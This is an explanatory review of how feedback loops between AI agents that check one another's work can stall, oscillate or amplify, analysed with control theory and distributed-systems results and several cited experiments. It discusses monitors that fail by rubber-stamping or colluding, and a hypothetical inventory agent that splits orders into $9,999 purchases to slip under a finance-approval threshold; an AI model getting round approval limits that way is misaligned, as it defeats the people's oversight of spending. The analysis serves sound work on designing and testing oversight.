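# Runaway feedback when AI agents supervise one another

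## What mutual supervision between AI agents is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes actions in steps and sees their results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as plan, act, observe, repeat. A chatbot answers and then waits for its user, whereas an agent checks what its action did and changes course if the action failed (Gradient Institute, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*). Agents make mistakes, and they work faster than people can review them, so one obvious remedy is to have a second agent review the first. If each agent then responds to the other, they form a feedback loop, which can run without finishing, swing back and forth, or grow.

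Suppose a company wants a 500-word notice telling customers about new prices. A writer agent drafts it, and a checker agent compares the draft with the company's instructions and sends back objections. The checker is a *monitor*, an agent that checks another agent and can report, correct or stop it. The writer may dispute an objection, and the checker must then defend or withdraw it. The notice goes out only when the checker has no objections left and the writer has no open disputes, so each has to satisfy the other.

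Suppose the first draft is 600 words long, 100 too many. The size of the change the checker makes for a given error is its *correction strength* (called gain in control theory). If the checker asks the writer to cut 50 words, the writer returns 550 and the error halves. *Loop gain* is the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a disturbance, here one half. *Delay* is the number of steps between an error and its correction. The delay is two drafts if the comments on draft two arrive after the writer has finished draft four. *Damping* is any mechanism that makes successive responses shrink, slow down or stop, such as a limit of five rounds.

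Some answers are either right or wrong, such as the date in the notice on which the new prices start. The *correction rate* is the chance that a round of review turns a wrong answer right, and the *corruption rate* is the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. The checker can cause corruption just by questioning a correct date, if the writer gives in. An *external check* is evidence that the agents cannot change by talking to each other, such as the start date in the company's billing system or the output of a word counter.

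### One-way supervision, chains and circles

In *one-way supervision*, a monitor acts on a worker, and nothing the worker does changes who supervises the monitor or how. A diagram of it would show a single arrow from checker to writer. In its purest form, the checker reads the finished notice once and releases or blocks it.

In a chain of monitors, a checker agent checks the writer, an auditor agent checks the checker, and perhaps a person checks the auditor. Corrections run only down the chain, from the person to the writer.

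*Mutual supervision* is an arrangement in which agents influence one another's behaviour in a circle. The smallest circle has two agents, such as the writer and the checker, each influencing the other. Larger circles are harder to spot. If the auditor corrects the checker, the checker corrects the writer, and the auditor judges the checker by a progress summary that the writer produces, the summary completes the circle even though no two of the agents supervise each other directly.

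Whether agents are arranged in a line or a circle affects how long a disturbance can last. In a line, it passes each agent once and stops at the last, though it may well grow on the way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A procurement agent orders materials for the larger figure, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The tenfold error is very expensive, but it goes no further because no agent is left to react to the booking. In a circle, the last agent's response becomes new input for the first, so one disturbance can keep the agents responding indefinitely without further input from outside. Whether this happens depends on how strong and how late the agents'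 corrections are, which is a question for control theory.

The writer and the checker would form a feedback loop even if the writer had no right to dispute anything. The writer revises its draft in response to the checker, the checker responds to the revision, and the writer responds in turn. Supervision would formally be one-way, because the writer would have no authority over the checker, but each would still influence the other. To avoid a loop, the checker would have to give its verdict once and never see the revised draft. Any review that allows resubmission therefore contains a loop, so loops are much more common than the phrase "mutual supervision" suggests.

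### Livelock, oscillation and amplification

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and notes that the cycle can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. In *negative feedback*, the response opposes the disturbance, as when a writer cuts a draft that is too long. In *positive feedback*, the response reinforces the disturbance. For example, a checker flags a sentence as uncertain, and the writer adds a hedge, which gives the checker more uncertainty to flag.

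"Negative" and "positive" don't mean bad and good here. Supervision should work through negative feedback, as a thermostat does. Negative feedback can still fail if the corrections are too large or come too late.

In *livelock*, the agents keep acting and responding but the task never advances. The checker asks for a source for the start date. The writer answers that the source is in the instructions and asks the checker to confirm. The checker asks for the source again, and the draft is still unchanged after forty more messages.

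In *oscillation*, a state swings back and forth because corrections overshoot or arrive late. The checker finds the 600-word notice too long and asks the writer to cut 200 words. It then finds the 400-word version too short and asks the writer to add 200, which brings the notice back to 600.

*Amplification* means that each response is larger, or triggers more responses, than the one before. For example, if the writer adds a paragraph of explanation for every objection, and every new paragraph draws two objections, then one objection in the first round becomes 512 by the tenth.

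The categories overlap. An oscillating draft makes no progress, as in a livelock, and an oscillation whose swings widen is also amplification. But each leaves a different trace. In a livelock, the agents keep exchanging messages while the draft stays the same. In an oscillation, the draft keeps changing but returns to earlier versions. In amplification, some quantity rises from round to round, such as the number of objections, the word count or the cost.

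Agents can also escalate over who controls what. In another invented case from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, an inventory agent aims to keep products in stock, and a cash-flow agent aims to keep money out of unsold goods. The inventory agent raises its reorders to three months of buffer stock, and the cash-flow agent delays the purchase orders. The inventory agent then marks every order "critical". The cash-flow agent responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Neither agent is formally assigned to supervise the other, but each corrects the other's behaviour, and each move makes sense as a response to the previous one. The report classifies the case under conflicting goals, but its structure is a feedback loop with escalating responses.

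### Failures that resemble a runaway loop

*Deadlock* is the state in which every agent waits for another. For example, the writer holds its final draft until it gets the checker's comments, while the checker waits for that draft before commenting. The agents exchange no messages and spend no money. A simple timeout, such as one triggered by an hour without a reply, will catch this. But it misses a livelock, in which both agents always reply promptly and the log looks like diligent work.

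A single agent can also get stuck in a loop. The writer runs a spelling tool, the tool fails, and the writer sees the failure and runs the tool again. This loop runs through the tool rather than a second agent, so the fix belongs in one place. Hammond and colleagues allow that a single simple agent can get stuck in this way, but argue that several agents adapting to one another have more opportunities for instability. Their clearest illustration is Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of actions through trial and error. Under modest conditions, a single program using it is guaranteed to settle on the best policy. Several programs using the same rule, with goals that partly conflict, can cycle and never settle, a result Hammond and colleagues take from Zinkevich and colleagues (2005). An agent that behaves well alone may therefore behave badly with others. The parallel with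 the writer and the checker is loose, because Q-learners change their strategies as they go, whereas two language models in a review usually change only what is in the conversation.

The monitor can also fail by approving everything. Its correction strength is then zero, the exchange ends after one round, and the wrong start date goes out to customers. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues call a version of this "evaluator false consensus", in which the judging model tends to agree with the agents it judges or shares their errors. As evidence that models share errors, they cite an evaluation by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

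A checking agent that approves everything has the opposite problem from a runaway loop, and a designer who fixes one problem can easily cause the other. The easiest way to stop a writing agent and a checking agent from arguing is to make the checker more agreeable, but then it stops checking the work.

### Who has described the risk

In the broadest account, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which groups of agents fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors behind them. One factor is "destabilising dynamics", which includes feedback loops as well as cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts in a whole system's behaviour.

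The argument that feedback loops are a risk draws on the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders reacted to one another on the US stock market, and on the theory of non-linear dynamical systems, which uses equations to describe how a set of quantities changes over time. When agents adapt, their strategies are among those quantities. The authors acknowledge that research on such dynamics has mostly used small, abstract games with simple AI systems, and that they knew of no chaotic behaviour in the leading AI systems of early 2025. They also note that many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe are effectively multi-agent systems. Their main worry about those proposals is collusion, where the overseer and the overseen cooperate when they should not. They discuss runaway feedback more briefly, as one way in which individually tolerable safety problems might compound.

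Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, discusses cases closer to that of the writer and the checker in two reports for the Australian government. The July 2025 report by Reid and colleagues covers agents that a single organisation controls and lists six failure modes. Under communication failures, its summary mentions "conversational loops that derail task completion", which are a form of livelock. The chapter on communication discusses ambiguous wording and lost information but doesn't explain how the loops arise.

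That report gives a fuller account, under "conformity bias", of errors that agents reinforce in one another. Agreement works as positive feedback, because the more agents agree, and the more confidently, the greater the pressure on the rest to agree too. Extra rounds of discussion don't reliably fix this. Too few rounds may stop the group short of a good answer, and too many can weaken a good first proposal through repeated compromise, which is corruption in the sense defined above. These claims rest on published research about language models and on made-up scenarios. In one scenario, a panel of agents planning a product launch follows a single member's bias towards social-media campaigns and drops the channels that would have suited the market.

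The August 2026 successor, also by Reid and colleagues, extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. It no longer lists conversational loops as a failure mode, and it now divides mutually reinforced error into two forms. In "false consensus" the agents converge on a wrong conclusion, and in "shared-understanding drift" they adapt to one another until their common vocabulary and files no longer match the facts. The report also adds destabilising dynamics, both oscillation and amplification, but places them in markets rather than in supervision. In its hypothetical example, shopping agents all switch to the cheapest seller, the seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all switch again.

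The 2026 report has somewhat firmer evidence. Besides the research literature and the flash crash, it draws on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. It also cites a real incident from a public experiment called AI Village, where four agents spent four days looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up.

Those consultations suggest that designed interaction between agents was still rare in industry in mid-2026. Where companies did link tightly controlled agents, one agent usually passed the task to the next with its full context, and often only one was active at a time. The main exception was coding tools, in which a lead agent started several workers in parallel. A hand-off from one agent to the next goes in one direction, but it becomes a loop once the receiving agent can send the work back.

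## Control theory: how strong and how late a correction can be

The checker for the notice that swung between 600 and 400 words acted without delay and asked for changes twice the size of the error, which is a correction strength of 2. Control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback, gives an exact limit on how strong a correction can be before such swings stop dying out. This limit is lower when corrections arrive later.

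### One error and one late correction

Let e(t) be the error in draft t, here the number of words above 500. Suppose each draft keeps the error of the draft before it, minus a correction proportional to the error that the checker saw:

e(t+1) = e(t) − k × e(t−d)

Here k is the correction strength and d is the delay. When d is 0, the checker's comments are always about the latest draft.

With no delay, the equation reduces to e(t+1) = (1−k) × e(t), so every round multiplies the error by 1−k. A strength of 0.5 halves the error each round, and a strength of 1 removes it at once. A strength of 1.5 turns 100 words too many into 50 too few, then 25 too many, and so on toward zero. At 2 the error flips sign forever without shrinking, and above 2 it grows. A checker that always sees the latest draft can therefore correct by almost twice the error each round and still eventually get the notice to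 the right length.

If the comments arrive one draft late, the first two drafts are both 100 words too long, because the writer finishes the second before any comments come. Measured in hundreds of words, the errors start at 1 and 1, and each later error equals the previous error minus k times the error before that.

| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
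| k = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| k = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 | −1.34 | 1.72 |

In the middle row, draft three has exactly the right length (1 − 1 = 0). The writer then receives the comments on draft two and cuts 100 words as instructed, so draft four comes out 100 words short. The comments on draft three call for no change, so draft five is just as short. The pattern repeats every six drafts. With a strength of 0.5, the length still overshoots, but the swings shrink to a quarter of their size every four drafts. With 1.2, each swing is larger than the last. With this delay, the loop settles only if the strength is below 1, which was the ideal strength without delay.

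The ceiling for any delay comes from looking for solutions in which each step multiplies the error by the same number z. Putting e(t) = z^t into the equation gives

z^(d+1) − z^d + k = 0.

The number z can be complex, with a size that determines whether the error shrinks or grows and an angle that makes the error swing. Kipnis and Komissarova (2006) prove in *Stability of a Delay Difference System* that the error dies out from every starting point exactly when every solution z has a size below 1.

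With k at zero, one solution is 1 (an error that nobody corrects stays as it is) and the others are 0. A small positive k pulls the solution at 1 inwards, so weak correction always works. Raising k further eventually pushes some solution out to size 1, where the error neither shrinks nor grows. To find that point, write the equation as k = z^d × (1 − z) and let z have size 1 and angle θ. The right-hand side then has size 2 sin(θ/2) and angle dθ + θ/2 − 90°. Since k is an ordinary positive number, the angle has to be zero, and the smallest θ for which it is zero is 180°/(2d+1). Putting this into the size gives the ceiling, in radians:

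k must lie between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4d+2)).

| Delay d | Ceiling on k | Length of one full swing at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 steps |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 steps |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 steps |

For long delays, the maximum correction strength a monitor can safely use is close to π/(2d+1), where d is the delay, so doubling the delay roughly halves it. Longer delays also make the swings slower. With a delay of 5, a log of ten drafts may look like steady movement in one direction.

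Kipnis and Komissarova credit the result to Simon Levin and Robert May, who published it in a journal of population biology in 1976. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the same ceiling in a different trigonometric form and proves that solutions cross only outwards as k rises, so the loop does not settle again at any strength above the ceiling.

The equation assumes that an error stays the same size until the checker's correction reaches it. If the writer also fixes some of the error unaided, so that only a fraction a survives each draft, any k below 1 − a keeps the loop stable however long the delay. Kipnis and Komissarova trace this condition to a 1922 paper by Cohn. For example, if the writer removes a fifth of the error in every draft, a checker with a strength below 0.2 can be arbitrarily late without making the loop unstable.

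### Loop gain and the small-gain theorem

In the examples so far, the checker pushed against the error. Two monitors can instead reinforce each other. Suppose each scores how worrying a situation looks by multiplying the score it last received from the other by 1.1. Each monitor adds only 10%, but one trip round the loop multiplies the score by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. This factor is the loop gain, and after 20 trips the score is about 45 times its starting value.

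Delay matters much less here. Slower messages spread the growth over more time, but the product of the two monitors' factors determines whether it happens. If one monitor multiplies concern by 1.5 and the other by 0.6, the loop gain is 0.9 and the alarm fades, even though the first monitor amplifies concern much more than either monitor in the pair above. Testing monitors one at a time therefore can't show whether a loop of them is safe unless someone also multiplies the results.

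The *small-gain theorem*, which George Zames proved in 1966, turns this into a general rule. A component's gain is the largest possible ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. If every component has a finite gain, and the product of the gains round the loop is below 1, then disturbances of limited size produce only responses of limited size. *Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011), a chapter of an engineering handbook, presents the rule as one of the most commonly used of its kind. It is useful because it needs only rough information about the components. It applies whether or not they are linear, and whether their responses reinforce or oppose each other.

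The theorem is conservative because it uses so little information. It guarantees stability when the product is below 1, but doesn't determine whether a loop is stable otherwise. Teel and colleagues point out that two stable components can form an unstable loop, as the two monitors do, and that a loop can be stable even if neither component is. The writer and the checker are close to this second case. The draft in the equation keeps every past change, so enough small cuts could move it any distance from 500 words. This means it has no finite gain, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The loop still settles if the checker's strength is under the ceiling.

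### What happens when responses have a limit

In the linear equation, a swing that starts growing never stops. Real responses *saturate*, which means beyond some point a larger error no longer produces a larger response. A writer can't cut more words than the draft has, and a concern score stops at the top of its scale.

The bottom row of the first table has a strength of 1.2 and a delay of 1. If the checker can ask for a change of at most 100 words at a time, the errors become 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, and then repeat. They no longer grow, but they follow the same six-draft cycle that a strength of 1 produces without a cap. The cap keeps the notice from getting absurdly long or short, but the agents still never finish.

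Saturation has a different effect on the two monitors that raise each other's concern. If the scale stops at 10, both scores climb to 10 and stay there, so the log shows no swing. Each monitor stays at maximum alarm because of the other's score.

### A model of late verification in a group of agents

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply this theory to language models. It appeared in June 2026, and a revision of 16 September withdrew or narrowed several of its claims. The paper's starting point is that a claim spreads among the other agents during the time a verifier takes to read it, look up evidence and reply.

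In the model, each agent's belief about one claim is a single number, and its error is the distance between that number and the truth. A few agents, the correctors, always hold the true value. In each round, the other agents' beliefs move towards those of their neighbours. They are also pushed towards the truth in proportion to their error some rounds earlier, and faulty agents pull them away from the truth by a constant amount.

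A network like this looks much harder to analyse than one writer and one checker. However, if influence between any two agents is equally strong in both directions, the errors split into separate patterns that don't affect one another. In one pattern, for instance, everybody is wrong in the same direction, and in another, one half of the network disagrees with the other half. Each pattern x follows a slightly extended version of the equation for the notice:

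x(t+1) = a × x(t) − k × x(t−d) + f

Here f is the pull of the faulty agents, a is the share of the pattern that survives a round of discussion with the neighbours, and k is what Itkin calls the verification *dose*. If a is 1, discussion does not weaken the pattern, and the ceiling on the dose is as derived above. A lower a raises the ceiling at any delay of two or more rounds. At a delay of two rounds, the ceiling is 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio) for a = 1, 0.78 for a = 0.5, and 1 for a = 0. As long as a lies between 0 and 1 for every pattern, the pattern with the highest a sets the limit for the whole network.

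Keeping the dose under the ceiling makes the loop stable, but if faulty agents exert a constant pull, the group settles at a value that is generally wrong. In the simplest case, with a = 1, the remaining error is f/k, where f is the pull per round and k is the dose. If faulty agents pull beliefs by 0.1 a round and the dose is 0.5, the group ends up 0.2 away from the truth. At a delay of 5, the dose has to stay below 0.285, so the group ends up at least 0.35 away. A slow verifier thus makes the group less accurate even when nothing oscillates, because it has to use a smaller dose, which corrects less of a persistent bad influence.

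Messages between the agents can be late too. If they arrive with the same delay as the corrections, the two influences add up, and their sum has to stay under the ceiling for a = 1. Late discussion can destabilise the group without any verifier. Itkin gives an example with a delay of 2 in which agents move about 0.74 of the way towards agreement each round, which is above the ceiling of 0.618, so their disagreement grows. The June version concluded that equal delays are the worst possible design. The revision keeps the formula for equal delays but drops that conclusion.

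The model also gives a way to choose which agents should be correctors when only some can be. Itkin measures the network's vulnerability by adding up how far a constant push of fixed size would shift each pattern. The proposed rule is *greedy*, meaning that each step turns the agent that lowers this total most into a corrector. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction for the same number of correctors, by a standard theorem that applies because each extra corrector helps less than the one before.

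An example in the June version has three tightly knit groups of five agents, joined in a chain. Placing eight correctors by the greedy rule cut the total from 9.1 to 2.3, and the rule first picked the agents that connect the groups or sit at their centres. Choosing the agents with the most connections gave 2.9, and choosing at random gave 2.5. Random choice may have come close to the greedy rule because more than half of the agents were correctors, which left little room for improvement. The revision adds that the guarantee covers this total but not the average squared error, the more usual measure. Nobody has tried the rule on language models.

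### Where the evidence is strong and where it is weak

Itkin first checked the predicted ceiling on correction strength in a simulation without language models. Eight simulated agents, one of them faulty, received saturating corrections over a random network. Itkin raised the correction strength in steps until lasting oscillation appeared, at 1.017 times the predicted ceiling for delays of 1, 2 and 3 alike. In the June version, Itkin attributed the extra 1.7% to the stabilising effect of saturation. In the revision, Itkin claims only that onset matched the prediction to within the resolution of the sweep. That seems the better reading, since an identical ratio at three different delays probably reflects the step size of the search. At a delay of 2, one oscillation took 9.4 rounds, against a predicted 9.7.

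This is good evidence that the linear ceiling still marks the onset of oscillation when responses have a limit. It does not show whether language models behave like the equation, because the simulated agents were built from that equation.

#### When outside code supplied the correction

The clearest result with language models comes from debates about eight quantities with known values. Three agents exchanged estimates with one another and with faulty peers. In every round, a program outside the models took each agent's current estimate, subtracted half the agent's error from some rounds earlier, and showed the agent the result. The agents had instructions to follow this suggestion and their peers, and to use no outside knowledge.

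With a strength of 0.5, the equation predicts that the error dies out when the correction is immediate and grows when it is five rounds late. Qwen3.6-35B's typical swing was 4.8 times larger with the five-round delay than with immediate correction, and it was larger on all eight questions. Four other models, from Alibaba's Qwen team, Mistral, Microsoft and Google, also swung more on all eight. The estimates of these five models overshot the true value in both directions in 96% to 100% of runs with the delay, but in only one run with immediate correction. The sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, overshot in 58% of runs with the delay and in none with immediate correction, but the increase in its swings was not statistically significant.

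These effects are large, but the experiment's design nearly guarantees them. The program computed the correction from the equation and the prompt told the agents to obey it, so the result shows that language models can pass on an unstable signal, not that they generate one when they check each other's work. The agents did depart from the equation in one respect, because the error stayed below about 1 in the debates, whereas perfect obedience would have taken it to about 17 on the same scale, by the June version's calculation. This looks like saturation, but each run recorded only 22 states, too few to tell a lasting swing from one that is slowly fading, and the claim of a lasting swing no longer appears in the revision.

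The revision also corrects the delays from 1 and 6 rounds to 0 and 5, because the code had an indexing error. The comparison still holds, since the first condition remains stable in theory and the second unstable. The June version's claim that only a weak and prompt correction is stable was wrong, because a correction with a strength of 1.5 and no delay is also stable, with the shrinking back-and-forth described for the notice.

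Another statistical problem is that the "five of six models" result does not come from the planned analysis, which was to include only runs in which the estimates moved noticeably. For two of the models, no short-delay run passed that filter, so the planned comparison was impossible. For the other four, only five to seven questions remained. The result uses all runs instead, and the revision labels it exploratory.

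#### When a model checked facts

The other experiments are closer to ordinary supervision, and they did not show the predicted effect of delay. In a first set of debates, three copies of Qwen3.6-35B answered factual questions while a majority of their peers insisted on a wrong answer. A verifier with access to a relevant Wikipedia passage sent corrections. On 30 questions that the model got wrong without help, a moderate verifier brought about 80% of debates to the right answer, according to the June version. A verifier that forced agents to adopt its correction in full did so in about 40%. A critic that disagreed without evidence brought no debates to the right answer, and the majority answer flipped in 91% of rounds.

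The strength of the correction and the presence of an external check both seemed to matter, but delay had no clear effect. In a separate set of 360 debates, the swings did not grow with delay. They occurred even with an immediate verifier when the wrong majority was strong, and they disappeared when that majority was removed. The closest result to a delay effect came under strong correction and was not significant (p = 0.06).

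In June, Itkin explained this by arguing that an error measured as a distance from the truth can't overshoot zero, because an answer can't be more correct than correct. The loop therefore couldn't oscillate. Itkin withdraws this argument in the revision, because such an error can still cycle if faulty agents keep disturbing the loop. In a small example, the error repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1. Itkin also now calls the factual debates inconclusive. They used few questions, selected for difficulty, and their delays were mislabelled. The individual answers weren't saved, so they can't be rescored.

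A larger study in September was meant to fix these faults. It used 400 new factual questions and a newer Qwen model. The setup had three free agents, four peers that always gave the same wrong answer, and a verifier, which was another copy of the model with reference evidence in its prompt. Each question ran twice for 48 states, once with immediate verification and once with verification delayed by five rounds. Itkin logged all 226,800 requests in full.

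The outcome measure was how much the share of wrong agents fluctuated in the second half of a run. This requires every answer to be right or wrong, but the agents declined to answer about 27% of the time on one set of 200 questions and 12% of the time on the other. Itkin therefore calculated the most extreme results possible if each missing answer were counted as right or wrong. On the first set, the effect of delay on the fluctuation could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.21, and on the second, from −0.14 to +0.13. Since the measure can't exceed 0.5, these ranges rule out very little, and even the direction of the effect remains unknown.

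A later analysis counted abstentions as a separate category. The share of wrong answers then hardly differed between the two delays (11.8% with immediate verification and 11.1% with late verification on the first set, 7.8% for both on the second). The fluctuation in that share did not differ detectably either. On the second set, agents abstained 1.2 percentage points less often under late verification, which nobody had predicted. These results do not prove that delay is harmless, because the study tested one model at one correction strength, and nobody measured that strength in the equation's terms. If it was below 0.285, the theory predicts that a delay of five rounds would cause no lasting swings.

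This last gap is the main weakness of this line of work. The ceiling is a theorem, but to apply it to two agents reviewing each other's text, someone would have to measure a language model's correction strength in ordinary use and show that it is stable enough to be worth measuring.

### What a single number leaves out

Evidence conflicts on whether language models combine opinions as models like Itkin's assume. The usual starting point is the DeGroot model, in which each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports 315 experiments in which agents discussed a topic and generally converged. However, the DeGroot model correctly predicted whether the group would finish for, against or neutral only 32% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. By contrast, *Opinion dynamics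 and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that agents built on DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 followed averaging models closely, while Mistral Large fitted worst. The results may differ because only some language models average opinions, or because the prompts differed. Either way, a designer can't assume linear averaging.

Another assumption is that an agent carries its belief from one round to the next. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) had groups of agents assess stereotypes over ten rounds and found signs that they influenced each other only through the contents of the current prompt. If that holds generally, the delay and strength of a correction depend partly on how the software assembles prompts. For example, if the checker's comment on draft two is still in the writer's prompt at draft six, the writer may act on it again after already dealing with it, so that the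 same correction takes effect several times. The equation for the notice does not include this repetition.

The wording of a prompt can completely change how a loop behaves. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a single model's output back to it and tracked how the meaning of the text changed. Depending only on the instruction, the same model settled on a stable meaning, cycled among several, or drifted without limit. Correction strength would then depend on both the model and its instructions, and a small edit to a checker's prompt could push that strength across the ceiling without anybody noticing.

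Control theorists can handle components that they can't describe exactly, but their methods require bounds on how those components behave. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives stability conditions for one agent in a feedback loop, but says the required bounds may be hard to verify for language models. It leaves the case of several agents open, partly because different agents may control the quantities on which stability depends, so no single agent can certify the whole system. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats a language model's error as a disturbance from outside. If the disturbance is bounded, standard results show that the rest of the system stays within bounds. This approach is reasonable when a model occasionally advises a machine, but much less so when two models supervise each other, because each one's errors depend on what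 the other has just written.

Text also has more than one property, and corrections are rarely well aimed. Matsunaga's result covers a simple case, in which the error is a point on a page and the correction is a push towards the target. If every push is aimed 30 degrees to the same side, the ceiling on its strength at a delay of 1 falls from 1 to 0.68, and at 60 degrees it falls to 0.35. A checker that asks for a shorter notice and gets a vaguer one has roughly this problem, though nobody has measured the angle.

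In Itkin's equation, the correction always pushes towards the truth, but it arrives late. A language model used as a checker also has a corruption rate, so an exchange can go badly however strong or prompt the correction is.

The equation has no counterpart to livelock. In the equation, the correction changes the next draft whenever there is an error and the correction strength is above zero. In the livelock over the start date, the agents were as busy as ever, but the correction strength, measured on the draft, was zero throughout.

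## Distributed systems: how machines that watch one another get stuck or multiply work

In the livelock over the start date, the writer and the checker broke no rule and answered every message. Distributed computing, the study of programs on separate machines that coordinate by sending messages, describes such failures precisely. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that the field's theory also applies to teams of language models, whose members have only local information, communicate by message, work at the same time and sometimes fail. They also point out that agents write in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, and often fail by giving a plausible wrong answer, whereas the theory usually assumes well-defined failures such as a crash. Because of these differences, each classical result carries over only in part.

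### Safety and liveness

A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, such as the company sending a notice with the wrong date. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the company sending the notice. A system that does nothing satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property.

Livelock violates only liveness, so a monitor that looks for forbidden actions or silent agents finds nothing wrong. More logging doesn't solve this, because no finite log can prove that a liveness property failed when the good event might come with the next message. To catch a livelock, someone has to set a deadline, such as ten rounds. This replaces the liveness property with a safety property, and a log can prove that a safety property failed because it contains the bad event, in this case the missed deadline. The deadline will sometimes stop an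 exchange that would have finished in round eleven.

This reasoning applies unchanged to language-model agents, but progress is hard to define. A database has either stored a transaction or not, while a draft can change in every round without getting closer to completion. Agents' logs can also obscure safety failures. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that an entry a model made up looks the same in a log as one based on an outdated copy of a file.

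### Two proposers that keep overriding each other

The best-known livelock in distributed systems theory comes from Paxos, a protocol that lets a group of machines agree on one value even if some of them crash. *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) gives exact safety requirements, mainly that the group never chooses two different values. For liveness, it states only a loose goal, that the group should eventually choose a value.

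Some machines act as *proposers*, which put forward values, and others as *acceptors*, which vote on them. Every proposal has its own number. A proposer first asks the acceptors to promise to ignore all proposals with lower numbers. If a majority promises, the proposer asks them to accept its value. It can choose this value freely only if none of them has accepted one before. Otherwise it must use the value from the highest-numbered proposal they report. Any two majorities share at least one acceptor, so two different values can't both win.

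Two proposers can block each other as follows:

1. Proposer A gets promises for proposal 1.
2. Before A asks for acceptance, proposer B gets promises for proposal 2.
3. A asks the acceptors to accept proposal 1. They ignore the request, because they promised to ignore anything below 2.
4. A starts again and gets promises for proposal 3.
5. B asks the acceptors to accept proposal 2, which they now ignore, so B starts again with proposal 4.

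Competing Paxos proposers can block one another forever. *making paxos face facts* (2016) stresses that this can happen without a crash or a lost message. Lamport's solution is to elect a single proposer and have the others hold back. If the election goes wrong and two proposers act as leader, the group may stall again, but it still can't choose two values.

The stall requires only that each party can cancel the other's unfinished work and that each starts over when this happens. A legal reviewer and a brand reviewer would meet both conditions if any change either made to the notice cancelled the other's approval. Each restart would also waste much more computing time than in a database. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) contrasts database transactions, which finish in microseconds, with language-model calls, which take seconds to minutes. If all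 the agents are equally slow, a stall is no more likely than in a fast system.

The safety guarantee is less likely to carry over, because Paxos depends on acceptors that always keep their promises. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had agents announce their next move before making it. With three rounds of announcements, agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash did what they had said 76.2% of the time. If such agents followed Paxos only because a prompt told them to, they could choose two different values as well as stall. A designer who wants the guarantee should have ordinary code record and enforce the promises.

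### Why a monitor cannot tell a slow peer from a dead one

To elect or replace a leader, the machines must identify which of them are still running. A monitor that receives no messages from a peer can't determine whether the peer has crashed or is only slow.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that processes will reach a decision if even one of them may stop and messages can take arbitrarily long. In their model, each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and the processes have to agree on one of the two. Every message eventually arrives, but the processes have no clocks, so they cannot tell whether another process has stopped or is only slow.

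In the proof, a state is *bivalent* if both outcomes are still possible. The first step is to show that some starting state must be bivalent. Otherwise there would be two starting states that differ in the input of a single process and lead to opposite decisions. If that process stopped immediately, the others would behave identically in both cases and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. The second step is to show that from any bivalent state, some order of events delivers the oldest waiting message and leaves the system in a bivalent state. Repeating the second step produces an endless run in which every message arrives and no process ever decides. No process stops in this run, but the protocol fails because it has to allow for the possibility that one has.

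This theorem doesn't rule out agreement among AI agents. Agents run on computers with clocks, so they can use timeouts, which the theorem excludes. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, whereas the theorem covers only deterministic processes. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring a decision only with probability 1, which randomised protocols can achieve. But silence is still ambiguous, because an agent waiting for a long software test looks the same from outside as one that has crashed. A good timeout is hard to choose when normal steps take anything from seconds to minutes.

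Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, accept that monitors will make mistakes and ask how good they have to be. Their *failure detector* keeps a list of suspects. Typically, each process sends regular "alive" messages, and the detector adds a process to the list when its message is late. If the message then arrives, the detector removes the process and allows it more time in future.

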